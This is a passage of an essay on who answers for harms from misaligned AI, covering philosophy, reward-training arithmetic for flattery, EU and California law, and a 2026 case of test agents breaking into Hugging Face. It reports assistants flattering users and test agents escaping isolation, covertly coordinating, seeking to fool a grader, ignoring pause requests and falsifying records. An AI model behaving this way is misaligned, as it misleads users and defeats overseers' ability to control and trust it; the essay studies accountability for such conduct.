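Causing the harm is the least useful of these on its own, because so many people did. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a reward model learns to favor flattery if more than half of its 4,000 training comparisons favor it, and raters preferred the flattering answer in 2,400. No single comparison made a difference, since the other 2,399 would have been enough. But any 2,001 of the 2,400 would also have been enough, and each comparison in such a group is necessary to it. So every rater who preferred a flattering answer is a cause of the loss, along with the engineers, the managers and the user.

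### Having a goal and answering for it

Finding the agent might help narrow down who should answer for a misaligned system. If the system's flattery serves a goal, it seems that whoever has that goal should answer for the flattery.

A dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does in pursuit of its own goals. If a dog chases the neighbor's hens, its owner has to apologize, mend the fence and pay for the hens, even after spending months trying to stop it. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, notes that the law often makes keepers of animals liable without proof of fault, and connects this with the difficulty of attributing moral intentions to animals.

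A person can also contribute to a goal without being able to control it. Suppose the training pipeline as a whole has the goal of earning high ratings. A worker who ranked answers through an intermediary helped give the pipeline that goal and, on some views, is part of the pipeline. But the worker had no say in how the company used the rankings and may not have known what they were for.

The inference also doesn't cover habits. A system's flattery may be only a disposition, with no goal behind it, but the user loses as much as if there were one.

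Goals matter more to blame, since a company that wanted its users to depend on praise deserves more blame than one that failed to notice the problem. Porter and colleagues say the model itself cannot deserve blame, because an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. That reason is open to dispute, since Sripada's argument about reward functions might excuse people too. But even if a model could deserve blame, blaming it would achieve little. Timaite and Castelle point out in *Agents without Agency* that present models don't keep learning from what happens to them, so praise or blame has no lasting effect. A model also has no money to pay with, and its developer is the one who can repair its weights.

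### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that no one can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. On this account, people are responsible for an action only if they control it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

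A machine that learns while in use has no such manual. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay was also not a programming mistake in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility for what they do.

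This fits a continuously updated model better than a frozen one. A developer can run a frozen model on thousands of test prompts before anyone relies on it, and users get the same weights that passed the tests. Developers can also measure flattery in actual use. The programmer Simon Willison quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic, in which an automatic classifier found flattery in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

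Matthias replies that a statistic about how often elevators perform well does not rule out a particular error, and so does not settle who is responsible for it. That may be right about one late elevator, but someone who releases a product to millions of people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing who will suffer it. Suppose a million users ask about their relationships, the assistant flatters a quarter of them, and one flattered user in 10,000 makes a ruinous decision as a result. The developer should expect about 25 such decisions, though it cannot name the users who will make them.

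Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* raises a different objection, that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver. But if he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would wrong the parents a second time. They are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care. On Kiener's account, people owe such an answer if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. When a driverless lorry hits someone, those who may owe an answer include the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the designers of its alerts, the officials who checked it against the rules and the person using it.

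The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He denies that the driver is answerable, because the death does not reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener presents the argument as the best explanation of our reactions to such cases, not as a proof. If the argument is right, Matthias and Kiener can both be partly correct, because Matthias is mainly concerned with blame and liability, and Kiener with explanation. It could be that nobody is to blame for what happened to the bakery but a dozen people owe its owner an explanation. An engineer's sincere assurance that they did their best would not restore her savings, but Matthias observes that when nobody is at fault, societies already spread the cost of accidents through taxes and insurance.

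### Many hands

If a dozen people are responsible for a system, each can refer the user to another. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" among public officials, and in 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing. She added three other barriers to accountability: programmers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

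In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that machine learning has made all four barriers harder to overcome. Different people define the task, collect the data, choose the type of model, tune it and monitor it after release. Many teams start from a model that another company trained, and that model is itself the work of many hands.

Machine learning also gives engineers better excuses than ordinary software did. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumors with 94% accuracy, as its engineers promised. When it misses one, the engineers can say that it is performing as expected. But people decided that a 6% error rate was good enough. The engineers can also blame chance, since even changing the order of the training examples can alter how well such a system works. A company whose assistant flattered users in 6% of conversations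 could make the same excuses, but people would still have decided that this rate was acceptable.

Cooper and colleagues think developers can still be held accountable. They note that many computer scientists demanded methods for reducing unfair discrimination by algorithms rather than dismissing it as an unavoidable bug. The group recommends audits at every stage of development, not just of the finished product. They also favor strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if no one proves fault. They think tracing a harm back through borrowed components is difficult but possible. The experiments on emergent misalignment give them some support, since researchers could change a model's behavior by changing the share of bad examples in its training data. But a user with a complaint does not control that data, as the researchers did.

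This is why Cooper and colleagues also ask to whom a developer is accountable. They borrow the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability requires a *forum*, someone with the standing to demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. An explanation that a company publishes when it chooses, about matters it selects, does not meet this requirement.

### Responsibility without fault

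Floridi's proposal addresses harms that arise when many people each do something harmless. By default, everyone whose actions helped cause the harm is fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. This could include some artificial agents, if they can learn from what they do. Anyone who can show that they were not involved is no longer held responsible. Floridi compares this to sending an error back through a neural network to adjust every connection. The aim is to improve the next outcome, not to punish anyone, and the rule works best if everyone knows it in advance, which gives them a reason to restrain each other.

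Two Dutch rulings illustrate the proposal. Dutch cyclists may ride two abreast but not three. When a third cyclist joined a pair, the Supreme Court held all three responsible, because any of them could easily have fixed the problem. But when a fourth boat moored alongside three others where only three were allowed, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move. Both outcomes depended on who could easily correct the problem, which suggests that control matters more than Floridi's starting point of equal and full responsibility implies.

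The default would be harsh on many people who contribute to an AI system. A contractor paid by the hour might have to answer in full for everything a model later did, which would be a good reason to find other work. Floridi accepts that such a rule can be unfair and can make people too cautious. He replies that some unfairness is tragic and unavoidable, and that publicizing the rule reduces the rest. But nobody could have warned people about the rule before they wrote the internet posts that ended up in the training data.

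### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, blame is often spread very unevenly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car built to crumple in a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the plant's managers had ignored persistent trouble with its filters. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported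 that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how rules can put the blame on human operators. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to monitoring a computer had to fly the plane themselves. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilots can be at fault.

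The operators in these cases did make serious mistakes, and Elish chose the cases to explain a pattern, not to measure how common it is. In a counterexample she gives, the press blamed the computer after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer.

The person closest to a flattering assistant is its user. Small print telling her to check important answers could work much like the autopilot's certificate. The company would formally hand her control, whether or not she could tell flattery from deserved praise.

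### What each answer about the agent would imply

If the model is the agent, the natural remedy is to retrain or withdraw it. The developer benefits if people blame the model and consider the matter settled. Timaite and Castelle warn that describing AI systems as agents can draw blame away from the companies that make them. They are particularly worried that giving such systems legal personhood would allow what they call "agency washing". Attributing the flattery to a persona creates a similar problem, because a developer could retire that persona, give the next one a new name, and leave the training that produced both unchanged. But even if the model is an agent, the developer is still responsible for it, as an owner is for a dog.

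If the user and the assistant together are the agent, part of the remedy is to change how people ask for advice and what they see on screen about it. The developer again benefits, because it can say that the user's trust was partly to blame. In the earlier example that was true, since the user overestimated how selective the assistant's praise was. But users can only adjust their trust if someone tells them what has changed. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced its April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the changes to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little detail about them. Users can abuse this view too. Someone who coaxed an assistant into approving a reckless plan could say afterwards that "we" decided on it. *Behind the Paper*, a short essay about an academic article on human–AI "co-agency", argues that people's accountability can erode in this way when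 roles and boundaries blur, even though the people are still there.

If the training pipeline is the agent, the remedy is to change its data, rewards and procedures. Everyone who works on it can then avoid blame by truthfully saying that they did only a small part. A company can also dismiss one employee for what its procedures made likely. Treating the company as a group agent helps avoid both outcomes. In the earlier example of three reviewers who voted on separate requirements, the company released a model that each of them would have held back. It may be that none of them deserves blame for the result, but the company chose the voting procedure and owes an explanation for it.

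### Flattery stage by stage

None of the three views settles how to divide accountability among the people involved. That depends on what each person could foresee, control and correct.

The worked example can be used to measure each party's control. Suppose 40 raters each made 100 comparisons and chose the flattering answer in 60 of them. If one rater had always chosen the plain answer, the overall preference for flattery would have fallen from 60% to 58.5%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model would have flattered about 97% of the time instead of 98%. If the engineer had instead set $\beta$ to 1, the model would have flattered 60% of the time. The raters could have prevented the habit only as a group.

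| Party | Could foresee | Could control | Could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the guidelines | That loose wording might reward the wrong thing | The wording, but not how training uses it | The next version of the guidelines |
| Rater | Little beyond the answers on the screen | One comparison at a time | Almost nothing |
| Designer of the reward | That training can exaggerate a mild preference | The reward signals, their weights and $\beta$ | The next training run |
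| Release manager | Whatever tests and testers could reveal | Whether to release the model | The live product, within days |
| User | That praise may be unreliable, if she has been told | How far to rely on it | Her own plans, but not the model |

Whoever wrote the guidelines owes an explanation if the wording encouraged flattery, as a sentence about humility may have encouraged InstructGPT to hedge. OpenAI's 2025 guidelines discouraged flattery, so the people who wrote them had done that part of the job. A rater who followed the instructions owes nobody anything. A rater who clicked at random to finish sooner owes the company an explanation, but hardly owes the user one.

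The designer of the reward is in a very different position, because optimizers are well known to exaggerate and the designer controls the settings. But the designer may also have been told to raise users' ratings. Porter and colleagues say that a duty is appropriate only if it is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A manager who asks for higher ratings and less flattery, without saying which takes priority, has set a task that fails this standard and should answer for the result along with the designer.

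The release manager has the most to answer for, because release is the last point at which one decision can keep the model away from users. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the April update and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release tests did not yet cover any of this. So the company could have foreseen the harm. It later called the release "the wrong call" and said that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. Throughout its account, the company writes that "we" decided, which accepts accountability for the company, but outsiders cannot learn from the account who overruled the testers.

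The user is accountable for what she did with her savings, more so if someone had clearly warned her. That doesn't make her accountable for the assistant's habit, which she couldn't change or fully see.

### Accountability by foresight and control

These judgments suggest that each party should answer for its own stage to the extent that it could foresee the kind of harm that followed, control the choice that led to it, and correct it afterwards. This rule applies regardless of which system is the agent.

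The best objection is that harm can arise between the stages, even when everyone has done their own part acceptably. OpenAI tests many small changes to its models separately before combining them, as it did with the April update. Extending the earlier example with two reward signals shows how this can go wrong. In that example, the main signal favored plain answers by 0.3, users' ratings favored flattery by 0.5, and the model flattered in 27% of its answers. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, one team now lowers the main signal's weight from 0.75 to 0.7. Another team changes how the company collects users' ratings, which happens to increase the margin by which they favor flattery from 0.5 to 0.8. The company requires most answers to remain plain.

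| Changes made | Lead of plain answers in the combined score | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 27% |
| Lower weight only | 0.70 × 0.3 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.06 | 35% |
| Wider preference only | 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.025 | 44% |
| Both | 0.70 × 0.3 − 0.30 × 0.8 = −0.03 | 57% |

Each team meets the requirement when it tests its own change, but the finished model fails it. If each team were accountable only for its own stage, nobody would have to answer for the 57%.

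The rule must therefore make someone accountable for the combination, and the natural choice is whoever approves the release on the company's behalf. It must also count as foreseeable anything a party could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise, a company could reduce its accountability by not testing for flattery.

Even with those additions, some harms will occur that no reasonable test would have revealed. Under the rule, nobody deserves blame for these, and the user would bear the loss. That is a good reason to decide who pays separately from who is to blame. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm. Applied to the developer, it would compensate the user without requiring a finding that someone was careless. It would also make developers more cautious about releasing useful products, as Floridi worries his own proposal would.

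None of this would work without records, because people outside a company cannot otherwise know what anyone inside it could have foreseen. The company would have to keep at least:

- every version of the guidelines and of the instructions to raters, with the name of whoever approved each change and the reason for it;
- the sources of the training data, including which models wrote or graded any of it;
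- samples of the raters' comparisons, with how often they disagreed;
- every reward signal, its weight and the other training settings, with the name of whoever set them;
- test results for each change alone and for all of them together, including testers' informal doubts;
- who approved the release, on what evidence, and over whose objections;
- which model and which system prompt were in use at any given time;
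- when complaints arrived, and how long the company took to act on them.

If the bakery's owner knew when each model and system prompt was in use, she could match her own copy of the conversation to the version that praised her plan. The company would then not have to keep everyone's conversations for this purpose. She would still need someone who could compel the company to show her the rest.

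## How law and company practice assign responsibility

A court could order a developer to show the bakery's owner its records, but she would first have to name someone to sue. Philosophers haven't agreed on where the agent is, but courts and legislators have had to decide who can be a defendant. So far they have mostly picked companies, based on who offered, modified or used the system.

### A chatbot on an airline's website

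In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later refused because the airline did not allow it. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed the difference of $880. On February 14, 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

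Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* quotes the tribunal member's reply that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline was therefore responsible for what the chatbot told customers, as it was for the rest of the site.

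The case decides less about AI than this language suggests. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) points out that apparently nobody presented evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who designed it. The tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada had carelessly misled a customer, which did not depend on whether the chatbot had goals. Air Canada's argument would have been odd even if a human had given the advice, since employers are usually responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

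### California's rule on autonomous AI

California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

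If the bakery's owner sued in California, the developer could not escape liability by saying that the assistant had decided by itself to praise her plan. The developer could argue that her loss was unforeseeable, or that she was partly at fault for not checking the advice. She would still have to prove her case, because the statute only removes one defense.

The statute leaves open whether AI systems can be agents. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the statute's definition of AI, which covers machines that vary in autonomy and work toward "explicit or implicit objectives". A judge could accept that an assistant had its own goals and still hold the developer liable, much as a judge can accept that a dog wanted to chase hens and still hold its owner liable.

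### Providers and manufacturers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on the *provider*, the company or other body that develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* is anyone who uses a system, except for personal, nonprofessional purposes. A contractor who ranks answers is neither, so regulators hold the provider to its duties whoever ranked them. The bakery's owner would be a deployer because she uses the assistant for business, but she would have few duties, since most deployers' duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring.

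These roles can pass from one party to another. Someone becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on it, substantially modifying it, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system, and if it changes the system's purpose or affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

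A different test applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a company that modifies such a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's dispositions have changed. Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o a broad tendency to misbehave by training it on 6,000 examples, which would have used a tiny fraction of the original computing power. A company that did the same to a licensed model would not take on a model provider's duties under this test.

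The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027, and some until August 2028.

Regulators enforce the AI Act mainly through fines. The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation, and EU countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove that anyone was careless.

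The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn after its release affects it when they decide whether the product is defective. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. They lose this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. According to an introductory passage, a manufacturer also remains liable for harm from a product that it designed to be able to develop unexpected behavior.

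These provisions fit the earlier distinction between frozen and retrained models fairly well. The developer of a hosted assistant can update it at any time, so showing that the original version was safe would not excuse a harmful update. Someone who substantially modifies a downloaded model and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, although the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If retraining or continuous learning substantially changes a product, the changed version counts as newly marketed, so an assistant released in November 2026 could come under the new rules after a substantial change.

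None of this would get the bakery's owner her savings back, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used only for work. A user who became psychotic after a chatbot encouraged her delusions would have a better claim, if she could prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her harm.

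### Counting AI agents

A plaintiff also has to know which system caused the harm and whose it was. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that this can be difficult. They imagine an FBI investigation that involves instances of Claude and Qwen, Amazon's Alexa, and an AI-powered service that maps networks. An investigator might count 18 separate agents because each has its own tasks and memory, or count several as one because they act together.

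The proposal distinguishes two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity connects what an AI does to a human principal, the person or company it acts for. This requires telling AIs apart, or one person could be held responsible for another's AI. *Thick* identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. It matters when an AI acts against its principal's wishes, because a penalty can influence the AI only if it falls on something that will change its behavior in response.

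To establish both thin and thick identity, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its ownership records would establish thin identity. Thick identity relies on the AI managers' incentive to keep the A-corp's money and computing power, which would lead them to share control only with AIs whose goals were compatible with theirs. AIs would then sort themselves into units that courts could count, so judges would not have to choose between virtual instances, models and personas.

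A company could abuse this arrangement by putting a risky system into an A-corp with almost no money, leaving victims little to collect. Legislators could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, as they do for some other risky businesses. It is harder to ensure that AIs would protect their resources as the proposal expects, because in the largest known case of AI agents acting together, the agents gave a lot away.

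### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but many found ways to communicate. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

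The research organization METR sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. By "agent" they mean one run of a model on one task, which is a virtual instance. About 95% were instances of an internal research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The number of attackers therefore depends on what one counts:

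| What counts as the agent | How many attacked | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance | About 700 | Why some hesitated and others took charge |
| Each model | Two, as far as METR could tell | Why so many separate runs behaved alike |
| The group | One | How they achieved more than a single run could |
| The company running the test | One | Why the models were running under those conditions |

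**Each instance.** The instances treated one another as separate agents, even when they had the same weights and the same task. One new instance chose a name to distinguish itself from an earlier instance working on the same task. The earlier instance gave it its notes because the new one had much more computing budget left. Technical resets sometimes returned an instance to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, which seems to be why some instances kept copies of their notes on the message board, much as Otto relies on his notebook.

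**Each model.** In early July, OpenAI replaced the software the agents had been using to communicate, which wiped an earlier message board. New instances set up another within days. The tendency to seek help from other instances survived the loss of everything they had written, so it was probably in the weights. But the weights do not explain everything, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of instances and most never used the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models apparently tended to seek help when stuck, and the test gave many of them impossible tasks.

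Some agents called themselves a "collective". They divided up the work and developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing a plan, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR thinks they reached milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, though many of those believed they had already spoiled their chances. The group was more like one of Pettit's group agents than like strangers who form a human chain on a beach, because its conventions partly determined how it would respond to new events.

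The group was not very unified, however. According to OpenAI, agents disrupted one another's work and ignored requests to pause. The attack also faded after a large share of the runs, including those of its main coordinators, suddenly stopped. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers identified an interest in how the test was scored in 97 agents, but a wish to help the others in only 21. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, but if they are right, the agents' individual aims explain most of the decisions to join.

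Those aims rested on the agents' false belief that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. Many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool the grader, but OpenAI had not included that check. The plan to fool the grader makes sense only given that belief, which OpenAI's staff did not share, so it is hard to attribute the plan to the company.

OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed" and also traces the behavior to training. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, attempts to cheat by probing the test's surroundings became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began when models generalized from exercises in which they were supposed to work together. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July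 did not understand its significance.

By the standard of foresight, control and correction, these admissions put most of the accountability on OpenAI. Its staff could have learned more from the May observations, and they chose the safeguards and could stop the runs. An instance that no longer exists can't repair anything. METR's report assigns no blame, and its agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

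### What California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Bonta alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

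An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. Bonta alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that it discovered the attack through an internal security alert on July 19 and that it notified Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days before that alert.

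Bonta's description of the attacker is compatible with METR's. METR counts instances to explain how the attack unfolded, whereas Bonta needs a defendant that can obey a court order and pay. He does not deny that the instances were agents, and his complaint refers to "hundreds of individual autonomous AI agents". The dispute is largely about what OpenAI could have foreseen, a question that AB 316 still lets defendants contest.

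The penalty could still depend on how a court counts violations. Bonta wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. The maximum per defendant would be $1.75 million if a court counted one violation for each of the 700 agents, or $2,500 if it counted a single attack by OpenAI. A court could also count misleading statements or the people who relied on them, in which case the number of agents would not matter.

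The case is partly reassuring for Arbel, Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Thin identity was easy to establish because OpenAI had started every run. It would have been harder if agents from several companies had met on the same message board, since METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, though only in small tests. METR also needed AI help to read the long records, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

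The evidence on thick identity is less encouraging. According to the proposal, AIs will be careful about whom they share control with, but the agents at OpenAI shared information freely, often with no benefit to their own tasks, and did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. They might behave differently if they owned something they could lose, but nobody has tested this on such a scale.

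### What companies disclose about training

The leading AI companies publish a good deal about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes its guidelines for its models in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution. Companies usually also release a system card with each major model, which is a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results.

AI companies disclose much less about how training turns their intentions into behavior than about the intentions themselves. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's contractors at some length. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built the dataset or trained the model, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists data-labeling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data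 but doesn't name them.

| Part of the pipeline | What leading developers often publish | What they usually keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The principles a model should follow | How particular training examples and scores apply them |
| Raters | That paid workers took part | Their number, employers, instructions and disagreements |
| Reward design | General methods, and sometimes one signal | The full set of signals and their weights |
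| Data suppliers | Broad categories of source | Names, contracts and which models wrote the examples |
| Release | Test results | Who approved it and who objected |

Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A published reward signal would be easier for competitors to copy, and raters are entitled to privacy. But a company could publish its instructions to raters, or how often the raters disagreed, without naming anyone.

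Companies disclose more after a serious incident, but not everything. After the break-in, OpenAI published charts showing how cheating and unauthorized communication had increased during training. It also gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. However, it removed some context on the internal model's training and use from METR's public report, and it allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning.

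The law requires some disclosure, mostly about data. According to the legislature's summary of AB 316, California already required developers of publicly available generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers must also document their training methods and main design choices and give those documents to regulators on request, but they need not publish them. Neither law requires a company to publish its instructions to raters or the weights of its reward signals.

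Under the Product Liability Directive, once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The bakery owner could not use this procedure because her loss was purely financial. She would have to rely on the ordinary disclosure rules of the court that heard her case.
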